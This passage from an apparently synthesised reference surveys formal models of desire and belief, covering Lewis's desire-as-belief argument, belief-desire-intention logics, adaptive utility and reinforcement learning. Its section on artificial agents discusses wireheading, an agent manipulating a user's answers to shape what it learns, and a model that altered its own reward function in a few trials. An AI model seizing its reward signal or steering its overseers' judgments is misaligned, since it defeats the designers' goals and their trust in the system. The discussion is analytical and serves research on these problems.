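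## Logics and decision theories that tie desire to belief

In some formal models of an agent, a desire is a kind of belief, or always has the same strength as some belief. The definitions in these models determine whether an agent would go on avoiding egg salad after giving up the false belief that it had once made the agent ill. Researchers would have to run an experiment to find out whether people would. One can therefore work out exactly which cases such a model excludes and compare them with what people and animals do.

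### Desires computed from a list of beliefs

De Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024) describe a logic of this kind in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes*. Logicians usually represent what agents believe and want by listing every way the world might be, which quickly becomes impractical. For a game in which four players each hold five of 50 cards, the list would need about 5.5 × 10²³ entries. De Lima and colleagues instead start from a belief base, a list of the sentences an agent accepts, and compute everything else from it.

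Anna's case needs two basic sentences:

- *o*: Anna eats an olive.
- *g*: Anna feels pleasure. (The paper writes this as "good" and reads it as the agent getting a reward or feeling pleasure.)

The arrow → means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A state of the world consists of Anna's belief base, *B*, and the basic sentences that are in fact true. Her desires are all the sentences α for which α → *g* is in *B*. So if *B* contains *o* → *g*, *o* is one of her desires. A sentence for pain defines her aversions in the same way.

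Pleasure is a separate fact in this logic, so Anna can be wrong about it. If *B* contains *o* → *g*, and *o* is true but *g* is false, she is eating an olive she wanted and falsely believes that it gives her pleasure. If *o* and *g* are both true and *B* is empty, she is enjoying an olive without noticing. But the logic represents her enjoyment only while she is eating. Logicians define the arrow so that *o* → *g* is false only when Anna eats an olive and feels no pleasure. Therefore, if her mother wrongly tells her that she loves olives, and she believes it but never eats one, her belief counts as true.

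A belief base changes when learning adds a sentence to it or forgetting removes one. When Anna learns *o* → *g*, she desires olives without any further step. When she forgets *o* → *g*, she loses that desire. Some patients with amnesia, however, seem to keep preferences whose origin they cannot remember.

De Lima and colleagues illustrate the effect of learning with Bob, a boy whose mother wants him to tidy his room. Bob believes that tidying is tiring, that being tired is bad, that missing television is bad, and that crepes are good. At first he prefers not to tidy. His mother can threaten to ban television, promise him crepes, or persuade him that tidying need not tire him. Any two of these are enough to reverse his preference. She only has to change his beliefs about what leads to what, not his tastes. The instrumental account described Michelle's new interest in trees the same way.

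### What the axioms rule out

The logic has two kinds of belief. Anna explicitly believes a sentence if it is in *B*, and implicitly believes it if it is true in every state compatible with *B*. A state is attractive to her if it satisfies at least one of her desires. She is completely attracted to something if every state that contains it is attractive, and realistically attracted to it if this holds for every such state that she considers possible. Three axioms connect these notions:

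1. If she explicitly believes α → *g*, she is completely attracted to α.
2. If she is completely attracted to something, she is realistically attracted to it.
3. If she is realistically attracted to φ, she implicitly believes φ → *g*.

By the third axiom, Anna cannot want olives without believing, at least implicitly, that they would give her pleasure. Suppose she feels drawn to the olives on the bar but believes *o* → ¬*g*, that they would give her none. If the attraction is realistic, she must also believe *o* → *g*. The two beliefs imply ¬*o*, so she must be convinced that she will not eat an olive. Even then the attraction means little, because in this logic anyone with that conviction is both realistically attracted to eating an olive and realistically repelled by it. She does not eat an olive in any state she considers possible, so it is trivially true that every possible state in which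 she eats one is attractive. De Lima and colleagues accept this result, and comment that she has no realistic concern about what she has ruled out.

The converse of the third axiom does not hold, so a limited kind of belief without desire is possible. Let *s* mean that Anna tastes salt, and suppose that *B* contains only *o* → (*s* ∧ *g*), meaning that eating an olive brings both salt and pleasure. This entails *o* → *g*, so she implicitly believes that eating an olive brings pleasure. But the sentence in *B* does not have the form α → *g*, so she has no desires at all, including for olives.

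This is a poor model of Stocker's listless person, who can say outright that she would enjoy a swim and still not want one. Anna wants olives as soon as she adds *o* → *g* to *B*. She would also be attracted to them if she added the tautology *g* → *g*, "if I feel pleasure, I feel pleasure". That sentence has the required form, so adding it makes pleasure one of her desires, and everything she implicitly believes to be pleasant then becomes realistically attractive. Anna apparently lacked a desire for pleasure, as a defender of the instrumental account would expect, but it is strange that she could acquire one by accepting a sentence with no information in it.

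De Lima and colleagues define desires from beliefs, rather than giving each agent a separate list of desires, because this requires only one basic notion. They recognise that this commits them to a form of desire-as-belief and note that David Lewis argued against that thesis, but they leave how his argument applies to their logic for later work.

### Lewis's argument

Lewis formulated the desire-as-belief thesis in 1988 to refute it. He was defending a view that goes back to Hume, on which beliefs and desires are distinct and no belief requires a desire, even in a perfectly rational agent. Lewis (1999) summarises this view in *Desire as belief II*, first published in 1996, as the claim that people's actions serve what they value, given how confident they are of various things.

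The thesis concerns degrees of belief and desire. *C*(*A*) is how confident an agent is that *A* is true, from 0 to 1. *V*(*A*) is how desirable *A* is to the agent, on a scale that also runs from 0 to 1. *A*° (pronounced "*A* halo") is the proposition that *A* would be good. According to desire-as-belief, for every *A*,

*V*(*A*) = *C*(*A*°).

Lewis worked within a decision theory developed by Richard Jeffrey. In this theory, the value of *A* is an average of the values of the different ways in which *A* could come true, weighted by how probable each of them is if *A* is true. Suppose there are two ways for Anna to eat olives tonight, one good and worth 1, the other not good and worth 0. Then

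*V*(*A*) = 1 × *C*(*A*° | *A*) + 0 × *C*(¬*A*° | *A*) = *C*(*A*° | *A*),

where the upright bar means "given that". Desire-as-belief therefore requires *C*(*A*°) to equal *C*(*A*° | *A*). In other words, whether Anna eats the olives must have no bearing on whether it would be good for her to eat them.

An agent can meet this requirement but stop meeting it after learning something. Suppose that *A* and *A*° are independent and each have a probability of 1/2. A friend who knows tonight's menu and what is good for Anna tells her only that at least one of *A* and *A*° is true. Anna rules out the case in which both are false and divides its probability equally among the other three cases.

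| | Before | After learning "*A* or *A*°" |
|---|---|---|
| *A* and *A*° | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| *A* but not *A*° | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| *A*° but not *A* | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 |
| *C*(*A*°) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| *V*(*A*) = *C*(*A*° \| *A*) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Anna is now more confident that olives would be good, but they are no more desirable to her than before. Desire-as-belief would require her confidence and the olives' desirability to both equal 2/3.

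Saying that desire only roughly matches belief would not help much, because the gap can be large, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief*. If *A* has a probability of 0.1 and half of that falls within *A*°, then *V*(*A*) is 0.5, while *C*(*A*°) could be anything from 0.05 to 0.95. Hájek and Pettit also describe Lewis's 1988 argument, which reaches the same conclusion by considering an agent whose confidence changes without reaching certainty.

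The calculation assumes that the good case stays worth 1 and the other case 0, whatever Anna learns. Lewis defended a more general assumption, usually called Invariance, that learning that something is true does not change how desirable it is. Most replies concern either this assumption or the meaning of *A*°.

### Replies to Lewis

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, divide each possible world into a factual part, such as what Anna eats, and an evaluative part, such as what is good. They suppose that an agent treats the two as independent, so the probability of a world is the probability of its factual part times that of its evaluative part. Learning a purely factual proposition, such as that olives are on the menu, then never changes the agent's confidence about what is good. For such propositions, desire-as-belief and Invariance can both hold, and they still hold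 after further learning. What Anna's friend told her is not purely factual, since "*A* or *A*°" is partly about what is good.

Facts and values may be correlated for some agents, but Bradley and List reply that Invariance then loses its appeal. They imagine someone who is slow over 100 metres but good at the high jump, and so hopes that athletic merit depends more on jumping than on sprinting. If he learned that he was going to run the 100 metres well, he might hope for the opposite. On their view, Lewis's argument works only when facts and values are correlated in this way, and in those cases nobody should accept Invariance.

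Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) go further in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, arguing that Invariance conflicts with the usual form of Jeffrey's own theory. On the usual interpretation, the desirability of a proposition measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. A proposition that is certain to be true is no news, so its value is always 0. Suppose, for illustration, that surviving the day is worth 100 points more than dying. If Anna thinks she has an even chance of surviving, the news that she will survive is worth +50 and the news that she will not is worth −50. If she is already 99 per cent sure of surviving, the good news is worth only +1 and the bad news −99. In both cases, the average weighted by probability is 0. So survival becomes less desirable in this sense as she grows more confident of it, although she values her life as much as ever. The same objection applies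 to Arló Costa, Collins and Levi's (1995) argument against desire-as-belief in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, which also relies on Invariance.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject the simple thesis for a different reason. Suppose two friends fall overboard, and you are 95 per cent sure that it would be good to save either one of them. According to the thesis, your desire that one of them be saved has a strength of 0.95. You want both to be saved about twice as much, so that desire should have a strength of about 1.9, but a degree of belief cannot exceed 1. The example shows that desire depends on how good something would be as well as on how likely it is to be good. Broome (1991) proposed in *Desire, belief and expectation* that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, and argued that followers and opponents of Hume can both accept this.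 If Anna thinks it equally likely that a holiday would be worth 10 or 4, she should want it with a strength of 7. Bradley and Stefánsson think a thesis of this kind is consistent with decision theory if the contents of propositions about value are not fixed.

Hájek and Pettit likewise let *A*° vary with the agent's state of mind. If "olives are good" means "I approve of olives", the claim it makes depends on who says it, and perhaps on that person's attitudes at the time. Lewis's argument assumes that *A*° stays the same while Anna's confidence shifts, so it does not apply to this view. Lewis anticipated this move and thought it too easy, because one can almost always find some proposition with the right probability, and nothing makes it the proposition that olives are good. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories of ethics give independent reasons for letting the meaning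 vary.

In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell (2017) keeps Invariance but objects to Lewis's treating *A*° as an ordinary proposition that could be true or false independently of *A*. He argues that, if desire-as-belief is true, an agent's confidence in *A*° must be her confidence that something good happens *given A*. Learning "*A* or *A*°" could then never make the two numbers in the table differ. But Campbell acknowledges that earlier work by Lewis seems to show that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability like this one. If that work is sound, there may be no such proposition as *A*°, and desire-as-belief would fail for another reason.

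Even a successful reply would not show that beliefs about what is good produce desires in ordinary people. Bradley and Stefánsson treat the thesis as a claim about what rationality requires, and think that most people often violate it. A follower of Hume could accept that claim, which would make Stocker's listless person irrational but not impossible. In de Lima and colleagues' logic, by contrast, nobody can explicitly believe that something would please them without being attracted to it.

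### Putting "pleasant" for "good"

As Campbell notes, Lewis left open what being good consists in, so *A*° could mean that Anna would enjoy the olives. The calculation is the same. Once she learns that she will eat olives tonight or would enjoy them, her confidence that she would enjoy them rises to 2/3, while their value to her stays at 1/2. But some of the replies work better than others when *A*° is about enjoyment.

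Whether Anna would enjoy an olive is an ordinary fact about her, which makes Bradley and List's separation of facts from values harder to defend. Many other facts, including what she eats, are evidence about whether she would enjoy it. If she usually orders things she likes, then learning that she will order olives should make her more confident that she likes them. Bradley and List's fallback position is more convincing. Given that correlation, it is unsurprising if news that she will eat olives also changes how desirable they seem to her.

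Hájek and Pettit's reply does not fit pleasure well either. "I would enjoy olives" means something different for each speaker, but its meaning for Anna does not change when she becomes more or less confident about tonight's menu, because the claim is about her palate, which stays the same.

Changing the decision theory looks more promising. Byrne and Hájek (1997) suggest in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* that a defender of desire-as-belief could escape Lewis's argument by adopting a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would bring about, not by what it would be evidence for. Eating an olive does not change whether Anna is the sort of person who enjoys olives, so she should weigh the pleasant outcome by her overall confidence that she would enjoy one, which is 2/3 after her friend has spoken. Her desire would then match her belief both before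 and after her friend speaks.

Lewis might not have been persuaded, because he favoured causal decision theory as an account of what to choose but not as a measure of how desirable something is. Williams (2010) also argues in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that versions of the argument arise again under some formulations of causal decision theory. One formulation blocks them, but he finds it objectionable on other grounds. I think the causal calculation is right for the narrower question of whether Anna should *choose* the olives.

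The objection from degrees applies fully here. Anna may be almost certain that she would enjoy both an olive and a month by the sea, but want the month by the sea far more. So the best hedonic version of the thesis is probably Broome's with pleasure in place of goodness, which says that a desire is as strong as the pleasure the agent expects. In Berridge and Aldridge's terms, decision utility equals predicted utility. A defender of the hedonic thesis could accept that these utilities differ in irrational choices if the thesis were meant to describe only rational agents.

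However, the hedonic thesis is less plausible than the original as a requirement of rationality. Someone who has no desire for a thing she thinks good, all things considered, seems to be making a mistake, but if she thinks it merely pleasant she may not be, since she may care more about other things or care little about pleasure. She may also want to finish a dull book or visit a dying uncle without expecting to enjoy either. The thesis holds only for agents whose sole aim is their own pleasure, and the defences of a link between desire and goodness by Bradley and List and by Broome do not show that rational agents must have only that aim.

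### Keeping desire separate

Without desire-as-belief, Jeffrey's theory allows belief and desire to vary separately, and it can describe how some desires change. Suppose Anna gives a value of 1 to eating an olive with pleasure and 0 to eating one without. If she thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of enjoying an olive, then the value she gives to eating one, *V*(*A*), is 0.2. After enjoying her first olive, she raises the chance to 90 per cent, and *V*(*A*) rises to 0.9. It rises only because she already valued the pleasant case more. A listless agent who gives both cases a value of 0.3 can learn the same fact, and her *V*(*A*) will stay at 0.3. The theory can represent this agent, but it does not explain how she became listless or how Anna came to value the pleasant case more.

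Computer scientists and logicians also separate belief from desire in belief-desire-intention logics, which represent an agent's commitments to courses of action as well. These logics use relations, which are rules that pick out a set of possible worlds for each state of the agent. The belief relation picks out the worlds that the agent thinks possible, and the desire relation picks out those that the agent aims at. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published a logic in 1990 that had separate relations for beliefs and goals and defined intentions in terms of them. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff published one in 1991 that gave intentions their own relation too.

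The olive example can be modeled with three worlds. In world 1 she eats an olive and enjoys it, in world 2 she eats one without enjoying it, and in world 3 she eats none and feels no pleasure. If she rules out world 2, she believes that she would enjoy an olive. She wants an olive if she eats one in every world she aims at.

| Anna's state | Worlds she thinks possible | Worlds she aims at |
|---|---|---|
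| Believes she would enjoy an olive and wants one | 1, 3 | 1 |
| Believes she would enjoy an olive and does not want one | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Has no opinion and wants one | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Believes she would not enjoy an olive and wants one | 2, 3 | 2 |

Every combination is possible, even under a common restriction that agents aim only at worlds they think possible, since every row of the table satisfies that restriction. However, the restriction has an awkward consequence in the last row. Anna feels no pleasure in the only world she aims at, so she counts as wanting *not* to feel pleasure, when all she wanted was an olive. The modeller could avoid this by letting her also aim at world 1, which she thinks impossible.

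These relations describe Anna at a single moment and do not explain how she came to want anything. Suppose she starts with no opinion about olives and no desire for them, so she thinks all three worlds are possible and aims at all three. Then she eats an olive, enjoys it, and concludes that she would enjoy another. She no longer thinks world 2 is possible, so under the restriction she stops aiming at it. But she still aims at worlds 1 and 3, so she does not want an olive. For her to start wanting one, the modeller has to add a rule that removes world 3 from the worlds she aims at.

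That rule could be de Lima and colleagues' principle that whatever the agent explicitly believes to be pleasant becomes a desire, which would make the listless person impossible again. It could instead let the pleasure change the agent's aims directly, without going through a belief. If the modeller left the rule out, the logic would be compatible with anything Anna might believe or want after her first olive.

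## Agents that learn their own tastes

Economists and computer scientists have built models of agents that learn what to value. These models supply the rule that belief-desire-intention logics leave open. In many of them, a single number represents both an agent's belief about how much it likes something and its desire for that thing, so the agent cannot have one without the other.

### Uncertainty about one's own preferences

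Decision theorists usually assume that agents know their own preferences. Herbert Simon objected in 1955 that a creature doesn't know how much it likes cheese until it has eaten some. In 1975, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot proposed a theory of adaptive utility, in which an agent has beliefs about its own utility function and revises them by Bayes' rule as it tries things.

Houlding's *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (2008) gives the theory firmer foundations. He writes θ (theta) for the agent's true preferences, which it may not know, and *u*(*r*|θ) for the utility of a reward *r* if those are its preferences. The adaptive utility of *r* is the average of *u*(*r*|θ) over every possible θ, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each is. In his main example, a shopper who has eaten many apples but never a banana has to decide which to buy for lunch.

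Suppose, with invented numbers, that nuts are always worth 0.6 to Anna. Olives are worth 1 if she has a taste for them and 0 if she doesn't, and she thinks the two equally likely. The adaptive utility of olives is 0.5, so she takes the nuts. Then somebody hands her an olive, and it tastes good. One olive can mislead, so suppose the chance of this was 0.8 if she has the taste and 0.3 if she does not. Her new probability that she has the taste is

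(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

Olives are now worth 0.73 to Anna, so she takes them instead of the nuts. Her choice changes with her belief because she chooses based on that belief. The theory doesn't allow for a listless Anna who becomes sure that she likes olives but still doesn't want them.

It also gives tasting no special role. If a friend with similar tastes had recommended olives, and the recommendation was just as good a guide as tasting them, Anna's belief and choice would have changed by the same amount. This is reasonable for Houlding's shopper, who can ask friends about bananas, but it does not explain why rats so often have to taste a food in a new bodily state before they work harder or less hard to get it.

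The theory does explain why someone might want an olive out of curiosity. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) treat early trials as a way to gain information that improves later choices. If Anna will have three snacks and always takes nuts, her expected utility is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If she tries an olive first, she expects only 0.5 from it, but there is a 55 per cent chance that it will taste good and she will switch to olives. Each later snack is then worth 0.55 × 0.73 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.67 on average, for a total of 1.84. With only two snacks, trying the olive would give 1.17 against 1.2 for nuts, so she should stick to nuts.

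Houlding describes a study in which Erdem and Keane looked for this behaviour in three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them did slightly better than one in which they always buy whatever currently seems best. This is modest evidence that shoppers experiment in this way, but buying a new detergent out of curiosity provides little evidence about pleasure.

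Averaging over possible preferences requires a common scale. Doubling every number in one of Anna's possible utility functions would not change what she would prefer if that function were correct, but it would change the average and perhaps her choice. Houlding proposes asking how she would compare rewards in a gamble that also determined which tastes she had. Nobody can take such a gamble, and it is hard to know how she would choose. The problem is less serious if utility means pleasure, because Anna can ask how much she would enjoy an olive under each possibility.

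Houlding also assumes that θ never changes, so adaptive utility can describe someone discovering a taste but not acquiring one. Anna, for example, discovers that she preferred olives all along. He criticises Cyert and DeGroot for using the theory to explain fashions, which he thinks more often arise because people's actual preferences change.

People may also learn that what they took for one option is really several. Suppose Anna values olives at 0.5 without distinguishing green from black. On reflection, she realises that she values green ones at 0.8 and black ones at 0.2. The average is the same, but she can now choose green olives and do better than she would with nuts. She now prefers green olives, but only because she has specified more precisely what she already cared about. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that under quite general conditions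 an agent can expect to gain by refining its values like this before it acts. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

### Learning and learning about

The essay *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* distinguishes between learning and learning *about* something. An agent learns if its behaviour adapts to its surroundings, but it learns about something only if it represents that thing and corrects that representation using evidence. According to the essay, people learn about their own values, with the brain's reward signals as the evidence.

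Its narrator eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. He then learns that they are ant larvae, and his disgust lowers his opinion. Learning that they are healthy raises it again without any new feeling, because he already believed that health was valuable. Finally, he reflects that any insect in his mouth would disgust him, whatever his values were. He decides that the disgust is poor evidence about his values and partly restores his earlier opinion.

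This last step suggests a way to tell the two kinds of learning apart. Suppose Anna discovers that she ate her first olive after fasting for a day, when almost anything would have tasted good. If she wants olives because she learned that she likes them, her desire should weaken immediately. If the pleasure trained her to want them, her desire should persist, at least until she has eaten some disappointing olives.

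A commenter on *We Don't Know Our Own Values* objects that people's values often change. A teenager who thought some cause the highest aim of human life, and is later embarrassed by it, need not have had different values all along. The objection also applies to Houlding's fixed θ. It is most persuasive for ideals, since it is unclear what would make it true that the teenager never really held them. By contrast, Anna can discover how much she would enjoy an olive. But that is a fact about what she likes, and she might still have to come to want olives.

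### What a reinforcement learner stores

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives numbers called rewards and adjusts its behaviour in ways that tend to increase them. A model-free agent stores only a learned value for each action. After taking the action and receiving reward *r*, it changes the stored value *Q* to

*Q* + α(*r* − *Q*),

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If Anna reaches for the dish and gets an olive worth 8, and α is 0.5, the value of reaching rises from 0 to 4, then to 6 and 7 on the next two occasions. It contains no information about olives.

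A model-based agent instead stores what leads to what and how good each outcome is, and combines the two when it has to choose. If reaching brings an olive nine times in ten, and an olive is worth 8, reaching is worth 7.2. The table shows how various experiences affect each kind of stored information.

| Experience | Model-based: what leads to what | Model-based: value of an olive | Model-free: value of reaching |
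|---|---|---|---|
| Anna reaches for the dish and enjoys an olive | Reaching brings olives | Rises | Rises |
| Someone puts an olive in her mouth, and she enjoys it | No change | Rises | No change |
| She sees someone take the dish away | Reaching brings nothing | No change | No change |
| She keeps reaching and finds the dish empty | Reaching brings nothing | No change | Falls |
| Someone gives her an olive when she is full, and she dislikes it | No change | Falls for that state | No change |

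Goal-directed rats behave like model-based agents, since tasting the food away from the lever can change how much they press. Rats that have formed a habit behave like model-free agents. Rats that have to taste a food in a new bodily state before their pressing changes apparently rely on a remembered value.

In *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan suggests why some actions change sooner than others. In his model, a built-in evaluator responds to the body's present needs, while a learned route keeps old values. The evaluator contributes more when food is close, so a full rat immediately does less of the last action before the food. Earlier actions depend on learned predictions of their consequences, and these predictions change when the rat tastes the food in its new state. In a simulation, sensitivity to this tasting appears with practice and then fades as the action becomes a habit.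 Dayan also proposes that bodily need eventually controls the habit directly. This is hard to reconcile with the long-trained rats that kept pressing for food that had lost its value, and he acknowledges that the evidence on habits was unclear.

Neither a model-free nor a model-based agent separates belief from desire about olives. A model-free agent has no belief about them and no desire for what reaching brings, because it has learned only a tendency to reach. A model-based agent's value for olives, like the value that rats store for sucrose, could be either an expected pleasure or a desire. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that an agent's values may also lie in how it divides up the possibilities it considers. Someone who never distinguishes green olives from black could not want only one kind, whatever numbers she stored.

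### Liking as a loan

Dayan thinks animals have both "liking" and "wanting" because the benefit of eating something often comes long after the choice to eat it. The gut takes time to detect how nourishing a food was, and by then the animal may have eaten several other things. A pleasant taste lets the animal guess immediately that the food is nourishing.

To learn the value *V* of each stage of a meal, a standard agent compares what it expected with what it now has. It calculates an error,

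δ = *r* + *V*(next) − *V*(now),

and adds α × δ to the value of the present stage. If reward comes only after digestion, value has to work its way back from digestion to the taste of the food and then to the sight of it, which can take many meals. Dayan adds a term for a quick estimate, φ (phi):

δ = *r* + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + *V*(next) − *V*(now).

Pleasure is the change in φ, which rises when the animal tastes something sweet. This rise immediately makes the sight of the food more valuable. When digestion is complete, φ returns to zero. If the food was as nourishing as it tasted, the reward exactly offsets this drop. If it was not, the error is negative and the animal gradually stops valuing the food. Because the changes in φ cancel over the whole meal, they affect how quickly the animal learns but not what it finally learns. This method, called potential-based shaping, comes from a 1999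 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell on training artificial agents.

Dayan simulated three foods. The table shows the learned value of the sight of each one, calculated using his formula with α set at 0.5, for a simplified meal that goes from sight to taste to digestion.

| Food | Meal 1 | Meal 2 | Meal 3 | Meal 4 | Meal 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sweet, no nourishment (φ = 2, *r* = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0 |
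| Not sweet, very nourishing (φ = 0, *r* = 2) | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.63 | 2 |
| Fairly sweet, fairly nourishing (φ = 1, *r* = 1) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1 |

An animal could therefore "like" the first food and eventually make no effort to get it, while working hard for the second without "liking" it. As far as Dayan knew, nobody had done this experiment. Researchers have, however, let animals lick one liquid while a tube delivers another into the stomach. What reaches the stomach strongly affects how much the animals go on to consume. It also makes the flavour more pleasant, but by much less than it increases the motivation to consume it.

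Other findings are less clear. Sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, released as much dopamine in one part of the striatum as sugar did. This is expected if taste provides an early estimate, but researchers disagree about which dopamine pathways carry the later signal from the gut. For the theory to work, the estimate must also last until digestion, when the taste may be long gone. If φ fades too early, the simulated animal learns fast, then temporarily loses some of what it has learned.

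Dickinson and Balleine think pleasure determines how much a rat values the reward it works for. Dayan thinks pleasure sets this value only provisionally, and that what happens in the gut can override it. This could explain why Wassum and colleagues' hungry rats learned to work harder for sucrose even when naloxone had apparently stopped it from tasting better, since the sugar still reached their stomachs. The account is less convincing for pleasures that bring no later benefit. Dayan suggests that enjoying a picture may reflect how much it improves the viewer's ability to process what she will see in future, but he says it is unclear what the corresponding "wanting" would be.

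### Maximising reward and learning what to value

So far, reward has meant whatever the agent learns from, but some writers on artificial intelligence ask whether it is also what the agent wants. Dewey argues in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that reinforcement learning produces agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not what their designers want. Suppose a machine chooses snacks for Anna and receives a reward whenever she presses a button marked "good". If its goal is reward, it has as much reason to press the button itself as to find a snack she likes. Taking over one's own reward signal in this way is called wireheading.

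Dewey proposes value learners instead. Such an agent does not know which utility function, *U*, it should maximise, but its designers specify what counts as evidence. It scores an action *a* by considering each history *h* that might follow:

score(*a*) = Σ*ₕ* *P*(*h* | *a*) × Σ*ᵤ* *P*(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*).

To evaluate a plan, the agent considers how likely each history is, which utility functions that history would support, and how good the history would be according to them. If Anna pressing the button is evidence that she likes olives, but the agent pressing it is not, the agent gains nothing by pressing it. *Value learners and wireheading* explains that the agent cannot simply tamper with its utility function, because the rule for updating it is part of how the agent evaluates its plans, not a physical device.

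The designers still have to choose the rule well, because an agent may have reason to influence what it learns, as Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection*. Suppose the agent can make excellent olives, worth 10 by an olive-lover's standards, but only poor soufflés, worth 2 by a soufflé-lover's. If Anna's answer to a question determines which standard applies, the agent does better by asking her just after she has eaten a burnt soufflé. Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent designed to have no such motive.

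People face a similar problem when they decide whether to acquire a taste. Someone who judges by the tastes she would end up with has a reason to learn to love cheap wine, but she may avoid trying expensive wine if she judges by her present tastes. Houlding's agent does not have this problem because its preferences are fixed and it can only find out what they are.

### Knowing what brings reward without pursuing it

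In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) disputes the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. His example is someone who goes out for pizza. The taste triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "take a bite". She becomes more inclined to pursue pizza if she was thinking about pizza, and more inclined to pursue reward only if she was thinking about reward.

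Turner applies the same argument to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts away rubbish. The robot may later learn that it would get more reward by pressing the button itself. But its past rewards have strengthened its tendency to deal with rubbish, and pressing the button would change what it pursues, so by its current standards it has no reason to do so. Similarly, a person can know that a drug on the other side of the world would be intensely rewarding and still not travel there to take it. Theorems that guarantee maximum reward in the long run assume that an agent explores its options far more thoroughly than a real agent could.

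If Turner is right, an agent can know what would bring it reward and not want it, and can come to want something without ever having had a belief about reward. But by reward he means whatever changes the agent's later behaviour, which need not be pleasure, and he says he does not know how reward and pleasure are related in the brain. So a robot can know that pressing the button brings reward without believing that it would enjoy pressing it.

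Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. This test is much like offering Anna the pleasure tablet. Turner thinks that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. This concedes a good deal to the instrumental account, although he maintains that people also care about other things, such as their dogs.

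Turner's argument is strongest for algorithms that adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Critics reply that many other algorithms learn to estimate future reward and then choose the action with the highest estimate, which looks much more like pursuing reward. Turner later limited his claim to model-free algorithms that adjust behaviour directly, though he expected similar conclusions for some model-based ones. People and rats seem to learn in several ways, so the argument may apply to only part of what they do.

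In a later defence, TurnTrout admits that he was also wrong to assume that agents would not think about reward early in training, when their goals are forming. Language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a tendency to seek it. He still doubts that this will happen spontaneously, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, though this is one experiment with an older model. He also accepts that researchers cannot yet reliably tell why a model acted as it did, since different motives can produce the same behaviour.

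### A minimal specification

To cover all the cases, an agent must represent pleasure, belief and motivation separately. The specification below is this reference's own synthesis, not a published model, and its numbers are invented.

- *L* is the actual pleasure Anna would get from an olive in her present bodily state. It changes as soon as the state does, and falling ill after eating olives can also lower it.
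- *B* is the pleasure she expects. When she eats an olive and notices how it tastes, *B* moves three-quarters of the way to *L*. When someone tells her what to expect, *B* moves halfway to what they say.
- *W* is a motivational weight that does not depend on belief. Whenever she eats an olive, whether or not she notices the taste, *W* moves a quarter of the way to *L*. Testimony does not affect it.
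- *M* is her memory of eating olives. Noticing the taste adds an entry, forgetting removes it, and a convincing suggestion can add a false one. If she has already stored the belief as a fact about herself, it can survive when the entry goes.
- *k* is how far belief drives her choices, from 0 (not at all) to 1. It is fixed here at 0.5, but depression or injury might lower it.

The strength of her desire, *D*, is

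*D* = *W* + *k* × *B*.

*B* and *W* have separate values for each bodily state, but when Anna enters a new state, she uses the old values until she eats an olive. If she has no belief, *B* contributes nothing. Nuts have a strength of 3, so she chooses olives over nuts if *D* is above 3. She accepts a free olive if *D* is above 0.

| What has happened | *L* | *M* | *B* | *W* | *D* | What Anna does |
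|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet; she is hungry | 8 | None | None | 0 | 0 | Chooses nuts |
| She eats an olive and notices that she enjoys it | 8 | True | 6 | 2 | 5 | Chooses olives |
| She has never eaten one, but a friend says she would enjoy it (8) | 8 | None | 4 | 0 | 2 | Chooses nuts, accepts a free olive |
| She eats one, then loses both the memory and the belief | 8 | None | None | 2 | 2 | Chooses nuts, accepts a free olive |
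| After that, someone convinces her that she once hated olives (−10) | 8 | False | −5 | 2 | −0.5 | Refuses a free olive |
| She eats one when hungry, and is now full | 0 | True | 6 | 2 | 5 | Chooses olives and is disappointed |
| She then eats one while full | 0 | True | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | Chooses nuts |

When she is hungry again, she goes back to the values of 6 and 2 and chooses olives.

The Anna who heard about olives and the Anna who forgot them behave identically, although the first has only a belief and the second only a separate weight. If *k* were 0, the first Anna would still expect to enjoy olives, but *D* would be 0 and she would not want them. If *W* were always 0 and *k* were positive, the specification would reduce to the instrumental account, with *k* as the strength of her desire for pleasure.

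The next table shows which changes in her desire each earlier model reproduces. The models include de Lima and colleagues' logic and Zhang and colleagues' formula.

| Model | Tasting creates the desire | Testimony alone creates it | It survives loss of memory and belief | A false suggestion changes it | In a new bodily state, it changes only after a taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-base logic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
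| Adaptive utility | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Only if "an olive when full" is a separate outcome |
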